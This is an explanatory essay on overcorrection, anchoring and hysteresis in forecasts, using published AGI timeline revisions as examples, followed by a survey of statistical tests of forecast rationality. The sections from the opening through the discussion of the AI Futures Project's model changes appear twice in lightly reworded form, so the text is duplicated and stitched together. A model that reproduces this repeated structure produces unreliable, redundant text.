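# Overcorrection, anchoring and hysteresis in expert AI forecasts after surprises

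## What overcorrection, anchoring and hysteresis mean for a forecast

Overcorrection, anchoring and hysteresis are errors that a forecaster can make after a surprise. Overcorrection is moving a forecast too far, anchoring is moving it too little because of an earlier number, and hysteresis is letting the surprise affect the forecast after the evidence for it has gone. Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive are a convenient example. AGI here means an AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) gathers published forecasts in which several well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

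Probability theory provides a standard for how far a given piece of news should move a given forecast. Without such a standard, we can't call two reversals in three years irrational, even if they look bad.

### Updating in odds form

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a forecast of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule for revising a probability on new evidence is simplest when written in odds. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

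Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to the claim that some kind of AI system will exist by the end of next year. A laboratory then publishes a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds triple from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, so the forecast should rise to 25%. A colleague who began at 50% should move to 75% on the same result, because the correct forecast depends on the starting point as well as the news.

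Economists often describe departures from this rule with two exponents:

new odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (old odds)^d

A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule (a Bayesian) has c = d = 1. Given a likelihood ratio of 3, a Bayesian goes from 10% to 25%. A forecaster with c = 1.5 treats that ratio as 3^1.5, about 5.2, and goes from 10% to about 37%. With c = 0.5, the forecaster treats it as about 1.7 and goes to only about 16%. A revision is a forecaster's new forecast minus their previous forecast of the same thing. The evidence warranted a revision of 15 points, so the revision of about 27 points is an overcorrection and the revision of about 6 points is an underreaction.

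Anchoring is only one possible cause of underreaction. A forecaster might stop at 16% because she is anchored on the old 10%, or because she distrusts the laboratory. Her distrust may be sensible, in which case the likelihood ratio was never 3 for her. The exponent d covers another kind of mistake, which is giving the prior (the forecast before the news) too much or too little weight. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) treats this as separate from giving the news too much or too little weight. In the running example, a forecaster who reads the news correctly but gives the prior half its weight (d = 0.5) jumps to 50%. One who gives the prior one and a half times its weight stays at exactly 10%. So an overcorrection can come from too much excitement about the news or from forgetting why the forecast was low, and these need different remedies.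 One person can also err in both directions. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people tend to make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence.

In real cases, forecasters have to estimate the likelihood ratio themselves, and it is easy to get wrong. It depends on what they already expected. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes making this mistake in an essay written soon after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. A friend had remarked that intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations, and Carlsmith did not doubt it. Months later, researchers put 25 AI agents into a small simulated world, where they held a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith saw the picture, he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation ourselves. But he had already been nearly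 sure that something like this would happen, whether or not we live in a simulation. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and he should have barely changed his estimate.

### When the evidence turns around

If counter-evidence of equal strength then arrives, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3, the Bayesian multiplies odds of 1 to 3 by 1/3 and returns to 10%. A forecaster who took the first result at full value but gives the counter-evidence only half its weight stops at about 16%.

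| How the forecaster weighs the evidence | Start | After the evidence | After equal counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly both times | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Too strongly both times (c = 1.5) | 10% | 37% | 10% |
| Too weakly both times (c = 0.5) | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Correctly at first, then at half weight | 10% | 25% | 16% |

The forecaster in the last row shows hysteresis, a term from physics, where a piece of iron stays partly magnetic after the magnet is removed. The middle rows show how hysteresis differs from the other two errors. A forecaster who overcorrects consistently makes larger swings but ends up where she should be. A shock leaves a lasting effect after it is reversed only if the forecaster weighs the shock and its reversal differently.

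Such a forecaster's final estimate also depends on the order of the evidence. If the reassuring result comes first, at full weight, and the alarming one second, at half weight, the forecast falls from 10% to about 4% and then rises only to 6%. Someone with the same habit who sees the same two results in the opposite order ends at 16%, whereas a Bayesian ends at 10% in either order.

A miss can teach a forecaster that her method is worse than she thought, and she may rightly quote wider ranges for years afterward. A colleague who knows her full record should draw the same lesson about the method. Hysteresis in the strict sense is any difference that remains between their forecasts once both have the same evidence, including the record of past misses.

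### What a rational forecaster can predict about the next revision

A rational forecaster's present forecast should equal the expected value of her next one, averaged over everything that might happen. If she knows today that next month's news will take her from 10% to 25%, she already has the information and should be at 25% now. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. The property is the idea behind the common claim that a rational forecaster cannot predict the direction of her next revision.

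As Carlsmith points out, however, the popular wording is a little too strong. A forecaster can often predict the likelier direction of her next revision, even though her expected revision must be zero. Take the 10% forecaster before the laboratory reports, and suppose a positive result has a 60% chance if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. She then has a 24% chance of seeing a positive result, which would raise her forecast to 25%, and a 76% chance of not seeing one, which would lower it to about 5%. Her next revision will probably be downward, but the possible rise and fall cancel exactly when weighted by their probabilities. The same arithmetic limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. Carlsmith notes that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will later grow tenfold. Someone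 who thought it 60% likely that her 10% would reach 20% would have an expected future forecast of at least 12%, which contradicts the 10%.

The writer at FutureSearch saw that every forecaster who revised an AGI date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. He felt that he knew which way he would revise his own date next and concluded that he should probably make the change immediately, which is sound advice for probabilities.

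The rule that a forecaster's expected revision should be zero applies to her mean date for an event, but most people quote medians (the date by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened). Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived. Each year without AGI moves her median one year later, and she knows in advance that this has a 90% chance of happening. The rule still holds for her mean date, which has a 90% chance of moving one year later and a 10% chance of moving nine years earlier, for an expected change of zero. A forecaster's median can therefore drift steadily later even if she is making no mistake.

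### Why a reversal proves little

A forecast can rise and then fall back even when the rise was justified. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a forecaster who starts at 50% and receives two independent signals, each of which points the right way three times out of four. The first signal takes her to 75% or 25%. If the second disagrees with the first, she returns to 50%. This happens in 3/8 of cases, so even a forecaster who updates perfectly will often make a 25-point revision and then fully reverse it.

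Changes in forecast dates are even weaker evidence of overcorrection than changes in probabilities. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, so repeated large swings in it soon become suspicious. An expected value has no such limits, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however jumpy, could come from a perfectly rational person facing a wide enough range of outcomes. AGI forecasters do face a wide range. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI Futures Model* (2025), put about 9% on AGI by the end of 2026 and about 6% on its not having come even by 2050. Given that spread, moving the median by a year or two is a modest revision. The fact that many forecasters changed direction together adds little evidence of overcorrection, because they were watching the same model releases, so a dozen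 simultaneous changes are closer to one observation than to twelve.

Overcorrection and underreaction do show up in averages over many forecasts. The forecaster who went from 10% to 37% when 25% was right must later come down by about 12 points on average, because the event happens in a quarter of such cases. The one who stopped at 16% must later come up by about 9. Revisions therefore tend to be partly undone after overcorrection and to continue in the same direction after underreaction. Formal tests check for these patterns in long records, where chance reversals like those in the 3/8 example average out.

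### Revisions that only look like errors

The size of a revision does not by itself show that it was an overcorrection. If the laboratory's result had carried a likelihood ratio of 27, the correct revision would have been from 10% to 75%. Kokotajlo's revision of April 2026 shows how hard it is to judge overcorrection with real evidence. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up AI for software engineering. One reason for the change was new measurements by the evaluation group METR, which tracks the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. Kokotajlo had estimated that this length doubled every 5.5 months, and he shortened that to every 4 months. Anyone can check that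 change against the data. He also cut his estimate of the task length needed for the milestone from three years to one year, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If he overcorrected, it is more likely to have been in this second change, where he cut a parameter by a factor of three because of one impressive model.

A forecast can also move because the forecaster changed the model behind it. The December 2025 model put the median for a similar milestone, the "superhuman coder", about five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of April 2025. The group attributed about two of those years to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before the milestone, partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns and partly because it had a bug. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year,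 and so did counting the computing power that experiments use. New parameter estimates added the last year, of which only 0.6 of a year came from benchmark progress being slower than the old model had predicted. So very little of the five-year shift was a reaction to disappointing AI. I would still have some doubts about the rest if forecasters look harder for bugs when their forecast looks embarrassing than when it looks good, but that is a different fault from misreading the evidence.

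## What overcorrection, anchoring and hysteresis mean for a forecast

Forecasters can make three kinds of error after a surprise. Overcorrection is changing a forecast too much. Anchoring is changing it too little because an earlier number still influences the forecaster. Hysteresis is when the surprise still affects the forecast after the evidence for it has gone. Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive are a useful example, where AGI means an AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The chart of published forecasts in FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) shows that several well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

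Two reversals in three years look bad, but to call them irrational we need a standard for how far a given piece of news should move a given forecast. Probability theory provides one.

### Updating in odds form

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a forecast of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, which is used to revise a probability on new evidence, is simplest with odds. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

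Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to the claim that some kind of AI system will exist by the end of next year. A laboratory then publishes a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds triple from 1/9 to 1/3, so the forecast should rise to 25%. The correct forecast depends on the starting point as well as the news, so a colleague who began at 50% should move to 75% on the same result.

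Economists often describe departures from this rule with two exponents:

new odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (old odds)^d

A Bayesian forecaster, who follows Bayes' rule, has c = d = 1. Given evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, this forecaster goes from 10% to 25%, so the evidence warrants a revision of 15 points. A revision is the new forecast minus the same forecaster's previous forecast of the same thing. A forecaster with c = 1.5 and d = 1 treats the ratio as 3^1.5, about 5.2, and goes from 10% to about 37%. That revision of about 27 points is an overcorrection. A forecaster with c = 0.5 and d = 1 treats the ratio as about 1.7 and goes from 10% to about 16%. That revision of about 6 points is an underreaction.

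Underreaction has several possible causes besides anchoring. A forecaster might stop at 16% because she is anchored on the old 10%, or because she distrusts the laboratory. If her distrust is reasonable, the likelihood ratio was never 3 for her. The exponent d covers mistakes in weighting the prior, the forecast before the news. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) treats giving the prior too much or too little weight as a separate error from misweighting the news. In the running example, a forecaster who reads the news correctly but gives the prior half its weight (d = 0.5) jumps to 50%. One who gives the prior one and a half times its weight stays at exactly 10%. An overcorrection can therefore come from overweighting the news or from forgetting why the forecast was low, and these need different corrections. *Overinference from Weak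 Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people tend to make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, so one person can err both ways.

In real cases forecasters have to estimate the likelihood ratio themselves, and it is easy to get wrong because it depends on what they already expected. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example of his own mistake in an essay written soon after the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A friend had told him that intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations, and he did not doubt it. Months later researchers put 25 AI agents into a small simulated world, where they held a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith saw the picture, he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation ourselves. But he had already been nearly sure that such simulations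 would be built, whether or not we live in one, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1 and the right revision was close to zero.

### When the evidence turns around

If counter-evidence of equal strength then arrives, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3, the Bayesian multiplies odds of 1 to 3 by 1/3 and returns to 10%. A forecaster who gave the first result full weight but gives the counter-evidence only half weight ends at about 16%.

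| How the forecaster weighs the evidence | Start | After the evidence | After equal counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly both times | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Too strongly both times (c = 1.5) | 10% | 37% | 10% |
| Too weakly both times (c = 0.5) | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Correctly at first, then at half weight | 10% | 25% | 16% |

The forecaster in the last row shows hysteresis. The word comes from physics, where a piece of iron stays partly magnetic after the magnet that acted on it is gone. The middle rows show how hysteresis differs from the other two errors. A forecaster who consistently overcorrects has larger swings in her forecasts but ends up where she should be. A shock has a lasting effect only if the forecaster weighs it differently from its reversal.

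Such a forecaster's final estimate also depends on the order of the evidence. If the reassuring result comes first and gets full weight, and the alarming one comes second and gets half weight, the forecast falls from 10% to about 4% and then rises only to 6%. Someone with the same habit who saw the same two results in the opposite order would end at 16%, whereas the Bayesian ends at 10% either way.

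A forecaster who learns from a miss that her method is worse than she thought can rightly quote wider ranges for years afterward. A colleague who knows her full record should draw the same lesson about the method. In the strict sense, hysteresis is only the difference between their forecasts that remains when both have the same evidence, including the record of past misses.

### What a rational forecaster can predict about the next revision

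A rational forecaster's present forecast equals the average of what her next forecast might be, weighted by probability. If she knows today that next month's news will take her from 10% to 25%, she already has the information and should be at 25% now. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. People often express the idea loosely by saying that she cannot predict the direction of her next revision.

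The popular wording is a little too strong, as Carlsmith points out. A forecaster should expect her revisions to average zero, but she can often predict the likelier direction. Suppose the 10% forecaster is waiting for the laboratory to report, and a positive result has a 60% chance if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. She then has a 24% chance of seeing a positive result and rising to 25%, and a 76% chance of seeing no such result and falling to about 5%. Her next revision will probably be downward, but the possible rise is larger than the possible fall, and the two cancel exactly when weighted by their probabilities.

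The same arithmetic limits how much more worried a forecaster can expect to become. According to Carlsmith, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. If someone at 10% thought it 60% likely that her forecast would later reach 20%, her expected future forecast would be at least 12%, which contradicts her current 10%.

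Everyone in the chart who revised an AGI date between January and April 2026 had moved it earlier. The writer at FutureSearch had a fair idea of which way the next revision would go, and took that as a reason to revise at once. For probabilities, it is sound advice to revise as soon as the direction of the next revision is predictable.

The rule that a forecaster's expected revision should be zero applies to her mean date, but most people quote medians (the date by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened). Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived. Each year without AGI moves her median one year later, and she knows in advance that there is a 90% chance of this. Her mean date is consistent with the rule, because it has a 90% chance of moving one year later and a 10% chance of moving nine years earlier, so its expected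 change is zero. A forecaster's median can therefore move steadily later without her making any mistake.

### Why a reversal proves little

A forecast that rises and then falls back did not necessarily rise too far. In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, a forecaster starts at 50% and receives two independent signals, each of which is right three times out of four. The first signal moves her to 75% or 25%. The second disagrees with the first in 3/8 of cases, which returns her to 50%. So a forecaster who makes no mistakes will make a 25-point revision and fully reverse it more than a third of the time.

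Changes in forecast dates are even weaker evidence of overcorrection than changes in probabilities. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, so repeated large swings in it soon become suspicious. An expected value has no such limits, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however jumpy, could come from a rational person facing a wide enough range of outcomes. AGI forecasters do face a wide range. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In December 2025 he put about 9% on a dramatic acceleration by the end of 2026 and about 6% on there being no AGI even in 2050. With a spread that wide, moving the median by a year or two is a modest revision. The fact that many forecasters changed direction together adds little evidence, because they were watching the same model releases.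 A dozen simultaneous changes are closer to one observation than to twelve.

Averages over many forecasts are more informative. One forecaster described earlier went from 10% to 37% when 25% was right. Over many such cases the event happens a quarter of the time, so her forecasts must later fall by about 12 points on average. The forecasts of the one who stopped at 16% must later rise by about 9 points on average. Revisions therefore tend to partly reverse after overcorrection and to continue in the same direction after underreaction. Formal tests check for these patterns in long records, where chance reversals of the 3/8 kind average out.

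### Revisions that only look like errors

A large revision is not necessarily an overcorrection. If the laboratory's result had carried a likelihood ratio of 27, a forecaster should have moved from 10% to 75%. Kokotajlo's revision of April 2026 shows how hard it is to judge this with real evidence. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One reason for the revision was new measurements by the evaluation group METR, which tracks the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months and now thought it was doubling every 4, which anyone can check against the data. He also cut his estimate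 of the task length needed for the milestone from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If he overcorrected, it was more likely in this second change, because he cut the estimate by a factor of three in response to a single model.

A forecast can also move because the forecaster changed the model behind it. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecasting model put the median for a similar milestone, the "superhuman coder", about five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario. The group attributed about two of those years to giving AI less credit for speeding up AI research before the milestone, partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns and partly because it had a bug. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and accounting for the computing power that experiments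 use added about another. New parameter estimates added the last year, of which only 0.6 of a year came from benchmark progress slower than the old model had predicted. Little of the five-year shift was therefore a response to AI models falling short. The other changes could still reflect bias, since forecasters may look harder for bugs when their forecast looks embarrassing than when it looks good, but that is a different fault from misreading the evidence.

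Newspapers made the swing look even larger. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, complained that several had compared the old forecast's most likely year with the new forecast's median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its median falls later than its most likely year, so this comparison shows a delay even if nobody has changed their mind. The question can also change. In August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) specified that its dates would now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Some of its forecasters had already been assuming this, while the group's documentation had implied the opposite, so an earlier and a later date from the same person may rest on different assumptions.

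If enough optimists join a survey panel, its median forecast can shift even though no member has changed their forecast, and that shift is not a revision in the sense used here. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments), avoided this problem by comparing answers from the same people. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale on which credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individual participants moved in both directions, with 15% going up by more than one level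 and 11% going down by more than one.

Warnings need separate treatment because a warning is a decision, which depends on the harm from each kind of error as well as on the probability. Suppose a missed storm does nine times as much harm as a needless evacuation. The authorities should then warn whenever the chance of the storm exceeds 10%. If they warn at 12%, 88 in 100 of those warnings will be false alarms, but issuing them is still the right decision. If a disaster then teaches officials that a missed storm does more harm than they had supposed, they will lower the threshold and warn more often, even if their probabilities haven't changed. Whether they lower it too far depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

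Caution of this sort is a problem when it changes the forecast. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he ought to err on the side of caution, which for him meant pushing his AGI dates somewhat later. In the same note he said he expected his next update, one to three months away, to move toward earlier dates, and in April it did. A reader who takes the December median as his actual belief will conclude that he predicted his own revision. The added caution may be part of the explanation, because a date set deliberately late will tend to move earlier as evidence arrives. Without knowing how much later he pushed his dates, an outsider cannot tell how much of the April change came from news about AI and how much from dropping that caution.

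## How to test whether forecasters react too much or too little

A rational forecaster's errors and revisions should not be predictable from anything she knew when she made the forecast. Four statistical tests check past forecasts for violations of this rule. They need different data and tend to give different kinds of false results.

### Regressing errors on revisions

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed regressing forecasters' errors on their revisions:

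error = a + b × revision

The regression fits the equation error = a + b × revision to a long list of forecasts, where the error is the outcome minus the new forecast. The constant a captures any steady optimism or pessimism, and b is the error-on-revision coefficient. If a forecaster raises her forecasts too little on good news, outcomes tend to land above the new forecasts, so upward revisions go with positive errors and b is positive. If she raises them too much, outcomes tend to land below the new forecasts and b is negative. For a rational forecaster, b is zero.

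The forecaster from the previous section starts at 10% and is waiting for a laboratory result. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a negative one 1/2. If she overweights the news with an exponent of c = 1.5, then over many such cases b is about −0.4, so about 4 of every 10 points she moves are excess. If she underweights it with c = 0.5, b is about +1.2, so she should have moved about 12 points further for every 10 she moved.

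The test requires many cases in which the same person forecast the same outcome twice and the outcome then became known. Economists, unlike researchers in most other fields, have such data from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter with about 40 participants.

A consensus forecast can have a positive b even if no member of the group underreacted. Suppose a quantity has risen by 10 since the last forecast, and each forecaster gets her own imprecise reading of it. If the readings are as uncertain as the old forecast was, a rational forecaster moves halfway to her own reading. The errors in the readings cancel out in the average, so the consensus rises by 5 and is still 5 too low, which gives b = 1. Individuals can even overreact while their consensus underreacts, because each puts too much weight on her own information and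 none on everyone else's. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found this combination in many economic series.

Noise in the recorded forecasts pushes b below zero. If a forecaster who believes 30% writes 35% by mistake, her recorded revision is 5 points too high and her error is 5 points too low. One slip has moved the two quantities in opposite directions, which is the pattern that overreaction produces. For a rational forecaster whose slips are independent, the regression gives

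b = −σ² / (V + 2σ²)

where V is the variance of her true revisions (their average squared distance from the mean) and σ² is the variance of her slips. If true revisions typically measure 10 points and slips 5, b is −25/150, or about −0.17.

In that example, slips account for a third of the variance in recorded revisions. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, calculated that measurement error would need to account for about the same share to explain the negative slopes for individual inflation forecasts. They also estimated the total noise in those forecasts by removing the movements that forecasters shared and measuring the rest. To explain the slopes, measurement error would have to make up most of that noise. Since noise also has other sources, such as fluctuations in what a forecaster believes, they concluded that the negative slopes were probably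 real.

Bordalo and colleagues also checked for noise by regressing the error in one quarter's forecast on the revision of the next quarter's forecast. A typo in one forecast does not affect the other, and the slopes were still negative. This check can't rule out noise that affects both forecasts, as a forecaster's passing mood might.

Lasting differences between people bias b in the other direction. An optimist keeps getting bad news by her own standards, so she revises downward, and her forecasts still turn out too high. Her negative revisions coincide with negative errors, and pooling her with other forecasters makes the group appear to underreact. Running a separate regression for each person removes this problem but leaves little data, since half of the panelists in Bordalo and colleagues' surveys took part for 16 quarters or fewer. *Behavioral Impulse Responses* (Kelly, Malamud and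 colleagues, 2024) shows how much this weakens the test. In the same Philadelphia survey, the regression detected a departure from rationality in fewer than 20% of forecasters, while a test that also used each forecaster's errors at later dates detected one in almost 60%.

### Whether one revision predicts the next

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed a test that doesn't need the outcome:

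next revision = a + g × last revision

The test compares one person's successive revisions to a forecast of the same event, so it needs three forecasts to get one pair of revisions. A positive correlation between successive revisions suggests that the forecaster takes in news slowly, and a negative correlation suggests overcorrection. Nordhaus found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests on macroeconomic, energy and oil-price forecasts.

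Slow learning is only one explanation for a positive g. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, examined about 1,200 forecast adjustments and found a pattern that fits forecasters who dislike large, rapid changes. Someone who privately moves from 10% to 25% at once, but publishes 15%, 20% and then 25%, has a positive g even though her beliefs did not underreact. Her public forecast is still too slow, so readers should treat it as an underreaction whatever the cause. A consensus can also have a positive g because its members learn each other's information gradually. Noise pushes g below zero, as it does b.

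Forecasts of AGI dates pose a further problem because a median date can drift later without any mistake. Suppose half of a panel moves its dates a year later every year, and the other half moves them a fifth of a year later. Nobody is reacting to news, but the people who made large revisions last time also make large revisions this time, so the pooled g is strongly positive. Giving each forecaster a separate constant a removes steady drift, but it leaves less data for estimating g.

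Each event supplies only a short series of forecasts, so researchers often have too little data for this test. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) proposed pooling the series for different events to make the test more powerful. The Bank of England's *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts* used seven events, each an annual inflation rate that respondents forecast every month for two years. Seven events provide more evidence than one, but a single oil shock could affect several of them.

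### Movement and uncertainty

A third test checks whether a probability moved more over time than the forecaster's growing certainty can justify. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty at any moment is p(1−p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and is zero when p is 0 or 100%. Augenblick and Rabin show that for a rational forecaster, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average, whatever news arrives.

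The proof takes one line of algebra. If the forecast is p now and q next time, then

(q − p)² − [p(1−p) − q(1−q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side, called excess movement, is the movement in this step minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, 2p − 1 is fixed when the forecaster states p, and a rational forecaster's q equals p on average. The right side therefore averages zero at every step, and so does the sum of excess movement over any number of steps.

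An invented forecaster gives the probabilities 0.20, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.45 in turn:

| Step | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.0900 | −0.0900 | 0.1800 |
| 0.50 to 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.0400 | −0.0600 | 0.1000 |
| Whole path | 0.1925 | −0.0875 | 0.2800 |

She has changed her mind three times and ended up less certain than she began, so her excess movement is 0.28, but she could still be rational. Suppose her first piece of news had a 40% chance of taking her to 0.50 and a 60% chance of ruling the event out. From 0.50 she was equally likely to go to 0.25 or 0.75, and from 0.25 equally likely to go to 0.45 or 0.05. A rational forecaster would then follow the path in the table one time in ten. Her excess movement would be −0.12 in the 60% of cases where the event was ruled out at once and would average +0.18 in the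 other 40%, so its expected value is zero.

The test therefore averages excess movement over many paths and divides the average by its standard error (the typical size of its chance variation). Having many observations does not by itself make the test reliable, because a thousand tiny changes may contain almost no information. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is that total movement should be at least 3, which would take about 16 paths like the one in the table.

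Even then the test often misses moderate errors. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who overreacted by raising every likelihood ratio to the power 1.2. The test detected the overreaction in 23% of simulations with 30 paths and 62% with 100 paths. Checking whether one revision predicts the next detected it in only 14% with 100 paths. They expect this check to do better than the test when a forecaster overreacts and then corrects herself in the next period.

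Noise again looks like overreaction. It adds 2σ² to expected excess movement at every step, so errors of 5 points add 0.005 each time. Over a year of weekly forecasts that comes to 0.26, more than the 0.25 of movement expected from a rational forecaster who starts at 50% and updates until the question resolves. Researchers can reduce the problem by using monthly forecasts instead of weekly ones, since the rule holds between any two dates.

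The test also misses some errors. A step that starts at exactly 50% always has zero excess movement, as the second row of the table shows, even if the revision was unreasonable. Overreaction to weak news and underreaction to strong news can cancel in the overall average, so Augenblick and colleagues analyze periods far from a question's resolution separately from periods close to it. A forecaster who never changes her 10% forecast has no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so she passes the test until the question resolves.

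For forecasts of dates, the corresponding rule is that the squared changes in a forecaster's mean date should add up, on average, to the fall in the variance of her date distribution. If her standard deviation is 10 years, the variance is 100, and a three-year change in the mean adds only 9 to the total. Most published AGI forecasts give a median and perhaps a range, which isn't enough to calculate this. It's easier to ask for the probability of AGI by a fixed year, under a fixed definition, and test that.

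### Whether an old miss still matters

Hysteresis calls for a comparison of forecasters who have the same evidence now but went through different surprises:

forecast today = a + k × current evidence + h × past miss

The past miss is an earlier forecast error, positive when the outcome was higher than the forecast. If old surprises affect forecasts only through the evidence they supplied, h is zero when the regression includes current evidence. A positive h means forecasters still lean in the direction of the old surprise, while a negative h means they still lean toward the forecast that the surprise contradicted, which suggests anchoring.

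Current evidence is hard to put into the regression because a miss is itself evidence. A forecaster who underestimated three AI models in a row has learned something about the speed of progress, and if the regression leaves that out, sensible learning will look like hysteresis. Augenblick and Rabin's reasoning suggests a partial solution, which is to regress the next revision on the past miss. For rational forecasters, the slope should be zero. If an old shock has left forecasts too high, they should tend to come down as its effect wears off. This test cannot detect an effect that never wears off, unless the outcome eventually shows that the forecasts were wrong.

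Rational forecasters can also disagree because they started from different priors, and a single shared surprise can't separate this from hysteresis. If everyone missed the same event, each person's miss is the outcome minus her old forecast, so it adds no information about her beyond the forecast itself. Separating the two explanations requires misses on several events, or forecasters who answered different questions and so had different surprises. A better test is to give two randomly chosen groups the same evidence in opposite orders, since the order should make no difference to a Bayesian's final forecast.

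Kelly and colleagues measure how long an error lasts by regressing the forecast errors at each later date on the original revision. If forecasters correct an overreaction at once, only the first slope is negative, and if they never correct it, all the slopes are equally negative. For economic forecasts three quarters ahead, about 40% of the overreaction remained two quarters later. This fading effect of a past revision is close to hysteresis, but it doesn't show why the correction was slow.

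### Questions that have not resolved

All four tests work on questions that have resolved, given enough of them. For AGI dates and extinction risk the choice is narrower:

| Test | Use before the question resolves | Common false result |
|---|---|---|
| Error on revision | None, because there is no outcome | Noise looks like overreaction |
| One revision on the previous one | Works with three or more forecasts of the same question | Gradual publication looks like slow learning |
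| Movement and uncertainty | Works for probabilities; dates also need a variance | Noise looks like overreaction |
| Effect of past misses | Works if the misses were on other questions that have resolved | Different priors look like hysteresis |

A researcher might try to keep the error-on-revision test usable by replacing the outcome with a later forecast. The "error" is then a later revision, which makes this a form of Nordhaus's test. Such tests can show that forecasts are inconsistent over time, but not that they are wrong, so a group that consistently applies a shared but mistaken model of AI progress will pass.

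Using only the questions that have already resolved creates a different bias. Before 2035, the question "Will AGI arrive by 2035?" can resolve only as yes. A sample of such questions resolved by 2030 would contain only cases where the event came early, so even good forecasts would look too low. Extinction questions have the opposite problem because nobody would be left to record a yes. Every recorded outcome is 0, so the error (outcome minus forecast) is always minus the forecast. When a forecaster raises her probability by 5 points, her error falls by 5, so regressing errors on revisions gives a slope near −1 even if she is perfectly rational.

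### What a handful of surprises can establish

The error-on-revision slope is very imprecise in small samples. In Bordalo and colleagues' data on nominal GDP, the standard deviation of consensus errors was about 2.4 times that of consensus revisions, so the slope's standard error is roughly 2.4 divided by the square root of the number of independent revisions. With five surprises, the standard error is about 1.1, and an estimate between −2 and 2 would be compatible with rational forecasting. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 600 revisions.

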